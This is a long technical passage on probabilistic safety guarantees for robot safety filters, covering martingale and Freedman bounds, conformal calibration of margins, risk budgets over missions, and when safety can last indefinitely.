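For pushes drawn uniformly from a disc of radius d, they derive Δ = 5d/3 and σ² = d²/2, both tighter than the values from the general method. They ran 5,000 trials and compared the share of runs that hit the obstacle with the theoretical bound, for several values of d and the retention factor.

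The bound depends strongly on the retention factor γ. For a robot 1 m from the obstacle, with pushes of up to 10 cm and a ten-second walk of 30 steps, the bound is 8% with γ = 1, 23% with γ = 0.99 and 99% with γ = 0.9. In a worst-case analysis with γ = 1, each step can bring the robot 16.7 cm closer, so a collision can be ruled out for only six steps, or two seconds.

This is still a simulation of a simplified model, and the designers chose the distribution of the pushes. Cosner and colleagues say the next step is a hardware test.

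### Comparison with input-to-state safety

Freedman's inequality can be compared with input-to-state safety on the test system from the earlier discussion of worst-case limits, which shrinks the state by 1% per step. Input-to-state safety guaranteed a level of −100 for that system. It assigns zero probability to falling below that level, but gives no bound on the probability of falling below higher levels. Freedman's inequality does. To bound the probability of falling below −ε, Cosner and colleagues apply it to h + ε instead of h.

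They simulated three disturbances with 1,000 samples each: one uniform on [−1, 1], one normal but truncated to the same range, and one that equals −1 with probability 1/6 and 0.2 otherwise. They state that all three satisfy σ ≤ 1/3, but the uniform disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the limit must apply to the variance. The simulated frequencies of leaving the safe set stayed below the bound for missions of up to 400 steps.

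For a 100-step mission that starts at zero, the worst case is −63. The formula limits the probability of falling below −40 to 0.3% and of falling below −20 to 20%. These bounds are more informative than the worst case but still far above the true probabilities, since −20 is more than five standard deviations away.

Over 400 steps the bound becomes almost useless. The worst case is now −98, and the formula bounds the probability of falling below −20 by 99.6%, even though the state is no more likely to be below −20 at step 400 than at step 300. The bound is loose because its threshold contains the factor γ^T, which is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.018 after 400. The proof weights an early surprise and the initial distance by the same high powers of γ, as if only the end of the mission counted, so it doesn't account for the protection that the pull towards zero provides throughout.

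### What a miss rate alone gives

Could martingale methods improve on the product bound when all the engineers have is a miss rate? Give them the strictest form, a miss probability of at most α in every state and after every history. On a covered step the next barrier value is at least γh(t). On a miss it could be anything, so the safe assumption is that the run ends there with a barrier value of zero. The average next value then satisfies only

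E[h(t+1) | past] ≥ (1 − α) γ h(t)

This is the barrier condition on average with the smaller retention factor (1 − α)γ, so Ville's inequality gives

P(safe for T steps) ≥ (1 − α)^T · γ^T h(0)/B

The last factor is at most 1, so the guarantee never exceeds the product bound (1 − α)^T and is usually much lower. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and a start at half the ceiling, the guaranteed probability of surviving ten steps is 16%, while the product bound gives 90%. The two agree only if γ = 1 and the robot starts at the ceiling. The product bound is a special case of Ville's bound, for a barrier function that equals 1 in the safe set and 0 outside.

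Freedman's inequality requires a bound on the size of the surprises and their variance, and a quantile gives neither. In the running example, with a margin of 1 cm and γ = 0.9, suppose the shortfall is zero on 99% of steps and 20 cm on the rest, independently across steps. The miss rate is 1%, the same as for the normally distributed shortfalls earlier, which almost never caused an exit. Here, every miss after the first second or so makes the robot hit the wall, and the probability of finishing the mission without hitting it is about 10^−26.

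Engineers can compute an average and a variance from the recorded scores, as well as a quantile, but a few hundred scores may include none of the rare large shortfalls that dominate the average and variance. The Hoeffding condition of Mestres and colleagues estimates the average from data, so it also requires known limits on the barrier value. Like marginal coverage, an average over calibration trials is not guaranteed to hold in each state.

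A known limit on the size of the misses can greatly reduce the risk bound. For the vehicle 5 m from the wall, with γ = 1, a miss probability of at most 1% after every history, and a mission of 100 steps, the product bound allows a risk of 63%. If the engineers also know that no miss reduces the margin by more than 1 m, the average loss is at most 0.01 m per step, with a variance of about 0.01 m², because the vehicle loses nothing on other steps. Freedman's inequality with c = 0.01 m then gives a risk of at most 1.7%. The 1 m limit is a separate assumption and can't be derived from the miss probability.

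An average alone is also a poor basis for bounding the miss rate. Mestres and colleagues use Markov's inequality to derive a condition that depends only on the average of h(t+1) − γh(t) and its largest possible value b. To guarantee a miss rate of at most α, the average must be at least (1 − α)b. If the next distance can exceed γh(t) by at most 5 cm, a 1% miss rate requires it to exceed γh(t) by at least 4.95 cm on average, so it must almost always be near its maximum. In their simulation, this condition became impossible to satisfy at a noise setting of 0.03, far sooner than any of the other conditions.

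### When adding up the steps works better

Much of the looseness in the sum of Cantelli bounds for the driftless walk comes from Cantelli's inequality itself. Applying Freedman's inequality to each step separately and summing gives a valid bound of about 7% for the 100 steps, but this is more than 20 times the 0.3% from applying the inequality once to the whole mission. A driftless vehicle that has crossed the wall by step 80 is probably still past it at step 100, so the sum counts the same bad runs many times.

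In a system with a strong pull back towards safety, summing per-step bounds can give a tighter result than the whole-mission bound. For the state that shrinks by 1% per step, the whole-mission bound on falling below −20 in 400 steps was 99.6%. Freedman's inequality, applied to the state at a single step, needs no factor γ^T because the threshold stays at 20, and the pull towards zero limits the accumulated variance to about 17. It bounds the probability of being below −20 at any given step by 0.014%, and summing over 400 steps gives 5.6%.

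The running example has a much stronger pull. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1 cm, the robot settles 10 cm from the wall, and a shortfall loses nearly two thirds of its effect within a second. Suppose that, after every history, the shortfalls average zero with a standard deviation of 0.43 cm and never exceed 1.5 cm. Freedman's inequality then limits the probability of being past the wall at any given step to 1.9 × 10^−6, and summing over 6,000 steps bounds the mission risk at 1.1%. With the same errors but γ = 1, no margin, and a start 50 cm from the wall, the robot's distance is a driftless walk. The whole-mission bound for ten minutes is then 33%, and the true risk for small errors is about 13%, much higher than for the robot that settles 10 cm from the wall.

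The sum works here only because the engineers know how thin the tails are. With the variance alone, Cantelli's inequality gives 0.96% per step, and 6,000 such terms add up to 58. Engineers who are sure of the 1.5 cm limit can set the margin to 1.5 cm, and the induction from the worst-case proof then keeps the robot safe with certainty, 15 cm from the wall instead of 10. The probabilistic calculation lets the robot go 5 cm closer, at a risk of about 1%. In a passage with walls on both sides, it reduces the free space that the filter needs from 30 cm to 20 cm.

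## Calibrating whole missions and dividing a risk budget

The bounds so far build a mission guarantee from statements about single steps. Engineers can also treat a whole mission as one trial and compute a conformal bound on its worst error. This bound covers every step at once.

### One score for a whole run

The score of a run is its largest shortfall:

S = max of s(t) over the steps t = 0, …, T − 1

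The engineers record n complete missions and set the margin q by the split conformal rule, applied to the n values of S with δ in place of α. If the new mission is exchangeable with the recorded ones, it contains no miss with probability at least 1 − δ. An exit requires a miss, so

P(safe throughout the mission) ≥ 1 − δ

Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because this argument doesn't use the union bound. A flat spot on a wheel causes its jolt in every run longer than ten seconds, so every calibration score reflects it. A calibration run that ends early in a crash has no complete score, but the guarantee still holds if the engineers set its score to infinity.

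For δ = 1%, the method needs at least 99 runs, or 16.5 hours of driving. The exact formula needs the same 594,000 steps and gives the same margin, the largest shortfall in the whole recording. However, the exact formula requires all the steps to be exchangeable, while the run score requires only exchangeable runs. If steps within a run are not exchangeable, the union bound can use only one score per run for each step of the mission. A per-step rate of 1.67 × 10^−6 then takes about 600,000 runs, or more than 11 years of driving.

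Hsu and Tsukamoto use the continuous-time version, in which the score is the largest model error at any instant of a run. In one of their simulations, a 2,000 kg car with a target speed of 20 m/s follows a leader driving at 15 m/s. The safe set requires a gap of at least one second's travel. Their learned model has no term for the square of the speed, so it cannot represent air resistance exactly. For five-second runs and δ = 5%, calibration gave an error bound of 0.102 on the predicted rate of change of the state. In simulations from 30 starting points, the filter with this margin kept the car in the safe set for the full five seconds, and the filter without a margin let it leave.

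With the margin and the paper's barrier rate of λ = 2 per second, the car settles only about 7 cm farther back than the 15 m gap requires. Without the margin, it settles exactly on the boundary, where any error in the wrong direction causes an exit. Thirty runs are too few to check the 95% figure, since a filter with a true risk of 5% would complete all thirty without an exit about one time in five.

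The same score works for a robot that has to estimate its own state. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use the largest distance between the true and estimated states over a run as the score. They require every state within the conformal bound of the estimate to be safe. In their simulation, a vehicle steers between round obstacles of radius 2 and measures only its position, with noise. With 500 runs and δ = 5%, they obtained a bound of 0.0742 for a five-second horizon. The bound covers only the sampling times, 50 per second, so they add about 0.0003 for the time in between, based on an assumed limit on how fast the estimation error can grow. Calibration requires the true state, so the method suits robots that can be tracked with better instruments in the laboratory than in service.

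### What the margin costs

If the shortfalls in a run are independent, a mission risk of 1% over 6,000 steps requires a per-step rate of 1.7 × 10^−6, the same rate that the product bound requires. The run score then gives the same margin as a per-step rate close to δ/T.

The margin needed for such a small miss rate depends on the tail of the error distribution. For normally distributed shortfalls, it rises from 2.33 to 4.65 standard deviations, or from 1 cm to 2 cm in the running example. It grows much more for errors with a heavier tail. If the probability of a shortfall larger than x falls as 1/x³ (a power-law tail of index 3), the margin grows as the cube root of the factor by which the miss rate falls. That factor is about 6,000 here, so the margin grows by a factor of about 18.

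Dependence between errors within a run reduces the margin needed. Suppose the floor consists of patches that each take ten seconds to cross, and the shortfall is constant on each patch. A mission then contains 60 independent errors instead of 6,000. The table gives the resulting margins when the robot settles at a distance from the wall of ten times the margin.

| Shortfalls | 1% per step | 1% per mission, constant on each patch | 1% per mission, independent |
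|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 cm | 1.5 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Power-law tail of index 3 | 1 cm | 3.9 cm | 18 cm |

If the shortfall stayed constant for the whole mission, the margin would return to 1 cm. The margin can't be smaller than that when every step has the same error distribution, because a margin that covers all steps of 99% of missions also covers any given step with a probability of at least 99%. The engineers don't need to know the patch lengths, because the recorded runs already contain the dependence between steps. The union bound doesn't use this dependence, so it would give the margin in the last column in every case.

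The run score still counts a harmless miss as a failure. With independent normal errors and a 1 cm margin, the probability of an exit during the mission was already about 10^−20, so the second centimetre of margin allows a proof but adds almost no safety.

The guarantee also covers only one mission of the calibrated length. An eight-hour shift contains 48 ten-minute missions. If all the missions are exchangeable and the margin is the largest of 99 run scores, the earlier exact formula applies with missions in place of steps. The probability that no mission in the shift contains a miss is 99/(99 + 48), or 67%, and over five shifts it is 29%. Running missions back to back may break exchangeability, because each mission starts where the last one ended, perhaps close to the wall, while the calibration runs started wherever the engineers placed the robot.

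### How the filter changes its own errors

The recorded runs have to come from the filter that the robot will use, but the engineers need those runs to choose the filter's margin. Hsu and Tsukamoto handle this by assuming that all the scores are exchangeable, even if different runs use different controllers. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail in the earlier example, where the model has the wrong sign for the effect of the input.

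The state is a single number x, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. The model is dx/dt = u, while the true system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the size of the model error is (2 + x)|u|. Runs last 2 time units and start at a random point between 0 and 1. During calibration the input is always −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall towards the boundary, but x rises, so every run is safe. The error grows with x, so it is largest at the end of a run, where it lies between 0.85 and 1.39. It stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs, so 1.34 becomes the margin.

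With λ = 0.5, the filter requires u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. For x between 0 and 1, the proposed input of −0.3 violates this, so the filter raises u to 1.34 − 0.5x. This drives the true system towards the boundary, and the factor 1 + x speeds it up. The initial error is between 2.5 and 2.7, about twice the margin, so every run begins with a miss. The run that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set after 0.63 time units, and all the others leave sooner.

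Increasing the margin doesn't help. At the boundary the filter's input equals the margin, and the error there is twice the input, so the error is always twice the margin.

The feedback can also make a filter too cautious. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that had to fly to a goal between columns. Their model ignored damping, which matters most when the vehicle changes speed sharply. A large margin made the quadcopter brake hard as it approached a gap, and the braking increased the model error, which made the large margin seem necessary. With a margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to go around the columns. Calibrating once on those flights gave a margin of 0.671, and with that margin the quadcopter flew towards the gaps and got stuck.

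In some systems the safety filter cannot affect the errors. Jahanshahi and Chen recorded their runs with the filter in place and repeated the calibration until the bound stopped changing. In their test system, the input acts on the true state and the estimate in the same way, so it cancels out of the estimation error, and repeating the calibration did not change the error distribution.

### Updating the margin in episodes

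Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by changing the margin in stages and allowing at each stage for the effect of the change. In each episode, the engineers record a batch of runs with the current margin and compute the conformal quantile Q of the run scores. Q is valid for the filter that produced the runs. To carry it over to a filter with a different margin, the method assumes a limit κ on the feedback. Two runs from the same starting state, with margins q and q′, may differ in their scores by at most κ|q′ − q|. The new margin must then satisfy

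q_new ≥ Q + κ |q_new − q_old|

For κ < 1, the smallest solution near the old margin is

- (Q − κ q_old)/(1 − κ) if Q is at least q_old;
- (Q + κ q_old)/(1 + κ) if Q is smaller.

Suppose the robot has been using a margin of 1 cm, its runs give Q = 2 cm, and κ is 0.3. The new margin is 2.43 cm, of which 0.43 cm allows for the change in the errors when the margin grows by 1.43 cm. If the old margin had been 3 cm, the new one would be 2.23 cm.

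The proof compares each new run with an imaginary run under the old margin from the same starting state. The old quantile bounds the imaginary run's score, and κ bounds the difference. This comparison requires deterministic dynamics, so that the starting state determines the entire run. The resulting guarantee applies to the particular calibration set drawn. With a confidence that the engineers choose, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the next episode's runs stay safe.

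That confidence requires a stricter quantile. For 200 runs, a target of 90% and 95% confidence, their rule uses the 198th smallest score, while the ordinary conformal rule uses the 181st. For δ = 1%, their rule needs about 15,000 runs per episode before it gives any margin, which would take 104 days at ten minutes per mission. Most of that requirement comes from the looseness of their formula. Under the exact Beta distribution, 299 runs are enough for the same confidence.

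The value of κ matters more. In the running example, raising the margin by 1 cm moves the robot's settling distance by 10 cm. If the shortfall changes by ℓ centimetres for every centimetre of distance from the wall, κ is about 10ℓ. The explicit rule requires κ < 1, so the shortfall must change by less than 1 cm over 10 cm of floor. The proof that the margins approach a stable value requires κ < 1/3, or a change of less than about 3 mm over 10 cm.

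Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also derive a formula for κ from the greatest rates at which the dynamics, the model and the controller can change. They acknowledge that this κ grows exponentially with the length of the run. In discrete time the formula contains the sum of Λ^j over all steps j, where Λ is the next state's direct sensitivity to the present state plus its sensitivity through the controller. For the robot beside the wall these are 1 and 0.1, so Λ is 1.1. The formula adds the two effects as if both increased a deviation, although feedback reduces it by a tenth at each step. Over 6,000 steps the sum has about 250 digits.

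They therefore suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, which gives up some confidence. In the maze with 17 obstacles, they set κ to 0.3 and ran 20 episodes of 200 calibration runs. The exponential factor in the formula is over 1,000 for these twelve-second runs, because the ordinary controller steers at 0.6 times the distance to the goal. The value 0.3 must therefore come from something other than the formula, and the guarantee holds only if 0.3 is a true limit on the sensitivity. Their other two experiments use 0.8 and 0.6, which the convergence proof does not cover.

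The results in the maze were still good. The margin settled within about two episodes, and the final margin covered the error throughout 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. The final margins of the three conformal methods differed by only about 6%: 2.246 for calibrating once, 2.336 for recalibrating without a correction, and 2.380 for the full method. This small difference explains the gap in coverage between the full method and the two simpler margins described earlier. All three methods kept every run safe, whereas 73.8% of runs collided when the filter had no margin. In this maze, therefore, having a margin of roughly the right size mattered far more for safety than correcting for the shift.

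### Testing the finished filter

Engineers can also fix the filter and then test it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* describes a two-phase version of this method. The first phase uses conformal prediction to set the threshold at which the system switches from its ordinary controller to a learned safe one. The calibration runs use a slightly different switching rule from the final system, which the paper acknowledges may invalidate the bound. The second phase freezes the finished controller, runs it from fresh starting states, and scores each run by the lowest value that h reaches.

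The circularity disappears here because nothing changes between the test and the deployment. By the ranking argument, a new run scores below the lowest of n test scores with probability at most 1/(n+1). So 99 test missions that all have positive scores, meaning all were safe, support a mission safety of 99%, averaged over the draw of the test runs, with no assumption about the model error. The test also counts only exits, so misses that don't lead to an exit don't affect the result.

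A test like this does not show what margin to use, and the engineers may use each test batch only once. If the true mission risk is 2%, the filter passes a test of 99 runs with probability 13.5%. If the engineers make a small change after each failure that leaves the risk at 2%, then test again with 99 new runs, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 77%. A claim of 99% after several failed tests therefore needs a larger final test or a risk budget that covers all the attempts.

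### Dividing a risk budget

If the miss rate at step t is α(t), which can differ from step to step, then by the union bound the mission risk is at most the sum of the α(t). Any schedule whose rates add up to δ therefore keeps the mission risk at or below δ. Equal shares of δ/T are the simplest choice, but seldom the best when some parts of the mission have less room than others.

Suppose the robot must spend 100 of its 6,000 steps in a doorway, where the filter needs free space of 20 times the margin. With equal shares and normal errors, the margin is 2.0 cm and the doorway needs 40 cm of free space. If the engineers give half the budget to those 100 steps, the per-step rate there rises to 5 × 10^−5 and the doorway needs 33 cm, while the margin elsewhere rises only from 2.00 to 2.06 cm. With power-law errors, the free space needed falls much more, from 3.6 m to 1.2 m, while the margin elsewhere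 rises from 18 to 23 cm.

The robot must fix the schedule in advance if the rates are marginal. If it allows more risk mid-mission because the floor looks dry, its choice depends on the situation, and a marginal rate may not hold in that situation. If the rates hold after every history, the robot may choose them as it goes, provided that the total never exceeds δ.

Run scores allow a similar division. If errors double in the last minute as the battery runs down, an unweighted score produces a margin large enough for the last minute and applies it to all ten minutes. The engineers can instead divide each shortfall by a weight, 1 for the first nine minutes and 2 for the last, and calibrate the largest weighted shortfall in each run. The margin at each step is then the calibrated value times that step's weight. The guarantee holds for any weights that do not depend on the calibration runs, so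 a poor choice makes the margins larger than necessary but does not reduce the coverage guarantee.

Part of the risk budget may have to cover failures other than model error. For example, a neural network trained as a barrier function can violate the barrier condition in some states. Hsu and Tsukamoto propose a second calibration to handle this. With the error margin in place, engineers record another batch of runs and bound the largest violation in a run. If the error bound fails with probability at most δ₁ and the violation bound with probability at most δ₂, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Even then, a violation of size ρ can lower the barrier value by up to ρ/λ, so safety is guaranteed only for runs that start far enough inside the set.

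A mission without a fixed end needs rates that add up to δ over infinitely many steps, such as δ/(t(t+1)) for t = 1, 2, 3, and so on. These rates must approach zero, but n calibration scores support no rate below 1/(n+1). With 99,999 scores, the smallest possible rate is 10^−5. If the budget is δ = 1%, the schedule δ/(t(t+1)) falls below that limit after 31 steps, or about three seconds.

Splitting the risk budget equally across steps makes it last longest, because every step then uses the smallest available error rate. The budget lasts δ(n+1) steps, or 1,000 steps here, which is 100 seconds. Collecting the scores for those 100 seconds takes 2.8 hours of driving.

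The robot could add to its scores while it drives. After t steps it has n + t scores and can use a rate of 1/(n+t+1). This hardly extends the mission, because the sum of these rates passes 1% after 1,005 steps. The sum grows like a logarithm, without limit, so any budget eventually runs out under this rule, even if all the scores are exchangeable.

A known error distribution would remove the data limit. For normal errors, the schedule δ/(t(t+1)) requires a margin of nine standard deviations after a year of continuous driving, or 3.9 cm in the running example. But no finite set of scores can establish the shape of a tail that far out. The margin would also keep growing until the filter had no admissible input.

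### Constraining the mission probability directly

A budget of per-step rates controls the mission risk only indirectly. If the engineers know the full distribution of the errors, they can compute the probability F(x, k) that a robot in state x stays safe for k more steps under a given controller, and then require F(x(0), T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, study controllers that plan under a mission-wide constraint, which limits the probability of a violation anywhere along the path. Model predictive control repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon, and its standard stochastic versions limit the probability of a violation at each instant separately.

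Suppose the risk of a whole mission is 1% at the start. With probability 1%, the next step brings a slip that raises the remaining risk to 10.9%. Otherwise the remaining risk falls to 0.9%. The average is still 1%, because the remaining probability of safety is a martingale under a fixed controller. A controller required to keep the remaining risk at or below 1% after every step might have no admissible plan after the slip, even though the original plan met the mission's target. Wang and Gros therefore require the remaining probability of safety to be preserved only on average.

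The average must include the bad outcomes. A controller that used one quiet step to take more risk, back up to 1%, would have a true mission risk of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10.9%, or about 1.1%. If it did this at every step, the excess would accumulate over the mission.

Planning over a whole mission is expensive, and a safety filter has to decide within a fraction of a second. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, replace the long plan with a check on the immediate future. They work in continuous time. For discrete steps and a fixed look-ahead of H steps, the check is the barrier condition on average, with the long-term probability of safety in place of the distance to the wall:

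E[F(x(t+1), H) | past] − (1 − δ) ≥ γ [F(x(t), H) − (1 − δ)]

If the robot starts with F at least 1 − δ and the condition holds at every step, averaging both sides shows that the expected value of F never falls below 1 − δ. The check covers only one step ahead, but F already contains the long-term information, and the engineers can compute it before the mission.

The vehicle from the previous section has errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 cm per step. If the errors are small enough to treat the motion as Brownian, the vehicle has a 1% probability of hitting the wall within the next 100 steps (ten seconds) when it is 2.58 m away. If it stood still apart from its errors, its expected F would decline slightly at each step, because the look-ahead always extends to a new step. To satisfy the condition at 2.58 m, the filter must make the vehicle retreat by 1.3 cm per step,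 or 13 cm/s. With a ten-minute look-ahead, the distance is 20 m and the retreat is 1.7 mm per step.

The certificate requires much more information than a conformal margin provides, because F depends on the whole error distribution in every state the vehicle might reach. A conformal margin gives only one quantile of the error, which holds on average over states. Any error in F carries over into the guarantee, because the filter uses the computed value as the true probability.

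### Safe for the next ten seconds

A guarantee with a moving look-ahead covers only the next H steps, not the whole mission. Suppose a robot, for as long as it is intact, has a 1% risk of crashing in each ten-second window. At every moment, its operators can correctly state that the next ten seconds have a 99% probability of being safe. A ten-minute mission contains 60 such windows, so the robot has a probability of 0.99^60, or about 55%, of completing it. For an eight-hour shift, the probability is about 3 × 10^−13. If the risks in different windows can depend on each other, the union bound guarantees only 40% for ten minutes.

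When a crash is irreversible, the averaging argument behind the myopic certificate fails as soon as a crash is possible. The argument requires the certificate's condition to hold in every state that the system reaches, and no input can satisfy it in a crashed state. The expected value of F is therefore not guaranteed to stay above 99% forever. Such a guarantee would have meant that fewer than 1% of the robots could ever crash, because the average includes crashed robots, for which F is zero.

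The certificate suits exits that the system can undo. A car that drifts over a painted line can steer back, and F can then rise again. Its expected F can therefore stay at 99% for years, with about one ten-second window in a hundred containing a crossing. That averages 0.6 such windows every ten minutes, which may be acceptable for a painted line but would not be for a cliff edge.

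## Unlimited operation: how fast safety decays and when it can last

On a long enough mission, the product bound (1 − α)^T falls to nearly zero. The robot's actual probability of staying in the safe set may fall far more slowly, and under some conditions it stops falling. This difference matters most for a robot with no planned end to its work, such as one that patrols a warehouse until it wears out. Its operators need to know how often it will leave the safe set in the long run, and whether it could never leave at all.

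### Three robots with the same guarantee

Take again the running example with independent, normally distributed shortfalls, whose standard deviation σ is 0.43 cm. After the first few seconds, the robot's distance from the wall varies around an average of q/(1−γ), with a standard deviation of σ/√(1−γ²). Dividing the average by this standard deviation shows how far away the wall is, in standard deviations:

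2.33 √((1+γ)/(1−γ))

| Retention factor γ | Average distance | Distance in standard deviations | Chance of being past the wall at a given step | Average time to an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 2.3 | 1% | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 cm | 4.0 | 3 × 10^−5 | 1 hour |
| 0.9 | 10 cm | 10.1 | 2 × 10^−24 | 10^15 years |

The margin and the miss rate are the same in every row, so the product bound is too, at about 10^−26 for a ten-minute mission. But the robot with γ = 0.5 completes such a mission about 85% of the time.

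With γ = 0.9, the robot has to lose 10 cm to exit, and a single normal shortfall exceeds 2 cm in only about 1% of missions. An exit therefore requires several large shortfalls within about a second, before the filter moves the robot back out.

### Heavy tails and steady errors

The figure of 10^15 years depends on the shape of the normal curve ten standard deviations from its centre, where nobody could have data. Suppose instead that the average is still zero and the miss rate still 1%, but the probability of a shortfall above x centimetres is 0.01/x³ for every x from 1 upwards. A robot with γ = 0.9 at its average distance of 10 cm then hits the wall after a single shortfall of more than 10 cm, which has a probability of 10^−5. The average time to an exit drops from 10^15 years to about three hours for γ = 0.9, and from an hour to about 80 seconds for γ = 0.5.

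A steady error undoes the protection differently, through small shortfalls that add up. Suppose the heavy crate from the earlier example is on board in one mission out of 100 and causes a shortfall of 1.5 cm at every step. A single shortfall does no harm, but with γ = 0.9, a robot that starts 50 cm from the wall is past it after 2.3 seconds. Any other γ below 1 only changes how long this takes. The overall mission risk is therefore at least 1%, however small the risk is in the other 99 missions.

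### The rate at which survival decays

A simplified robot is always in one of two zones, far from the wall or near it. At each step, a robot in the far zone stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to the near zone with probability 0.1. A robot in the near zone moves to the far zone with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and hits the wall with probability 0.1. A large fleet of these robots starts in the far zone, and any that hit the wall are removed. After a few steps, the survivors settle at 85.4% far and 14.6% near. One in ten of the near robots hits the wall at each step, so the fleet then loses 1.46% of its survivors per step.

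The probability of surviving T steps is therefore close to a constant times ρ^T, with ρ = 0.9854. The rate ρ is the leading eigenvalue of the process restricted to the safe set, represented here by the two-by-two matrix of probabilities of moving between the safe zones. The average time to an exit is about 1/(1−ρ), or 68 steps, and an exact calculation gives 70 for a robot that starts in the far zone. Once the split of surviving robots between the zones has settled, a robot that has survived 1,000 steps has the same chance of surviving further steps as one that has survived 100.

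For most systems nobody can compute ρ exactly, because the state varies continuously. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, give a bound that avoids the eigenvalue. It applies to Markov processes, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. They look for the smallest number of steps m such that the probability of an exit within m steps is bounded away from zero across all starting states. If r is the largest m-step survival probability over all starting states, the probability of surviving n steps is at most r^⌊n/m⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This holds because the n steps contain ⌊n/m⌋ blocks of length m, and the process survives each block with probability at most r, whatever its state when the block begins.

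In the two-zone example, a robot in the far zone can hit the wall in two steps but not in one, so m = 2 and r = 0.99. The probability of surviving 100 steps is then at most 0.99^50, or 61%. The exit probability is at most 0.1 per step in either zone, so the product bound gives a survival probability of at least 0.9^100, or 0.003%. The actual survival probability is 23%.

The two limits can also be equal. In the earlier example from Cosner and colleagues with a 30% risk at every step, the position at one step has no influence on the next, and a system with the best possible controller survives T steps with probability exactly 0.683^T. The probability of surviving ten steps is 2%, and the first exit takes 3.2 steps on average.

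### Absorbing sets

The probability of staying safe does not decay to zero if the system can enter an absorbing set within the safe set, meaning a set of states that it then stays in with probability one. Tkachev and Abate prove that if the safe set is compact and contains no absorbing set, and the process is weakly continuous, then the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state, and survival decays at least geometrically. In ordinary state spaces, compact means closed and bounded. Weak continuity roughly means that a small change in the present state makes only a small change in the probabilities for the next state.

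The proof uses the states from which the process stays safe for n steps with probability exactly one.

1. Call the set of these states A_n. Each A_n contains the next one, since surviving n+1 steps requires surviving n.
2. Suppose that no A_n is empty. The two conditions make every A_n closed and bounded, and a shrinking sequence of non-empty closed and bounded sets always has at least one point in common.
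3. From a state that belongs to every A_n, the next state also belongs to every A_n with probability one. The common states therefore form an absorbing set.
4. So if there is no absorbing set, some A_m must be empty, and from every state there is a chance of an exit within m steps. The two conditions also ensure that the largest m-step survival probability is attained at some state, so it is strictly below one. Geometric decay follows.

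Both conditions are needed. If γ = 1 in the running example, with normal shortfalls and unlimited floor behind the robot, the filter makes the robot retreat by an average of 1 cm per step. No set of safe distances is absorbing, because a normal shortfall can be arbitrarily large. But the safe set is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply. A robot that starts 1 cm from the wall has at most about a 2 in 100,000 chance of ever touching it, because it soon gets too far away. However, it can't do its task, because it backs away from its goal at 10 cm a second.

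A machine whose state x lies between 0 and 1 and halves at every step shows why continuity matters. At each step, it breaks down with probability x if x is positive, and with certainty if x is zero. Every state therefore carries some risk, yet starting from x = 1/2, the machine has a 29% chance of never breaking down. This is possible because the breakdown probability jumps to 1 at x = 0.

Tkachev and Abate also note that if any starting state has a nonzero chance of staying safe for ever, some starting states have a chance as close to one as desired. One state may have a 50% chance, for example, but then another must have a higher one. This is because, on a path that stays safe for ever, the chance of remaining safe approaches one over time, so the path must reach states with almost no risk.

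An absorbing set can be as small as a single point. Let the safe set be the interval from −1 to 1, and let each step multiply the state by 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. Only zero is absorbing, because enough consecutive multiplications by 1.4 would take any other state out of the interval. But the distance from zero shrinks by 5% per step on average, so it is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a state that starts at 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of reaching 1 at any time, however long the system runs. Tkachev and Abate compute probabilities of lasting safety using functions of this kind, which need to shrink on average only near the absorbing set. The example works because the noise fades as the state approaches zero, much as a robot's wheel slip fades as it comes to a stop.

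### How fragile the answer is

With γ below 1, a floor of limited depth and independent shortfalls, the theorem implies that the robot beside the wall can stay safe for ever only if no possible shortfall exceeds the margin. If the margin is 1 cm and shortfalls can reach 1.5 cm, an exit is certain eventually, because enough large shortfalls will at some point occur in a row. Starting 10 cm from the wall, the robot would need at least 11 steps with shortfalls near 1.5 cm to pass it. The earlier calculation for such errors put the risk of an exit during a ten-minute mission at no more than 1.1%, and the true figure may be very much lower, so the exit could still be a very long way off.

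Tkachev and Abate show that an arbitrarily small change to any process that can stay safe for ever can reduce its probability of doing so to zero, whatever state it starts in. The change adds, at every step, a tiny probability of jumping to a random position that may lie outside the safe set. If a robot takes ten steps a second and such a jump leads outside the set once in a billion steps, the robot survives about three years on average, and the extra risk in a ten-minute mission is 6 in a million. A small modelling error can therefore rule out lasting safety while barely changing the risk of a fixed-length mission.

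### What a controller can and cannot change

The theorem concerns a process whose controller is already fixed. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) lets the controller be chosen, and defines an infinite-horizon probabilistic controlled invariant set as one in which, from every state, some control policy keeps the system inside forever with at least a given probability. The corresponding robust set must meet a stricter condition, that from each of its states some input keeps the next state inside with probability one.

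Every probabilistic set of this kind provably contains a robust one, so no policy removes the need for a core of states in which the system can be kept with certainty. Conversely, a set qualifies at probability level p if it contains a robust core and, from every other state in the set, some input puts the next state in the core with probability at least p. One can therefore build such a set by computing the robust core and then adding all the states that can reach it in one step with at least that probability.

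Their theorem assumes that the inputs achieving a given survival probability form a compact set. It also seems to need a bounded safe set, though its statement does not include that condition. The retreating robot on an unlimited floor meets the stated assumption and has a high chance of staying safe indefinitely, yet it has no robust core.

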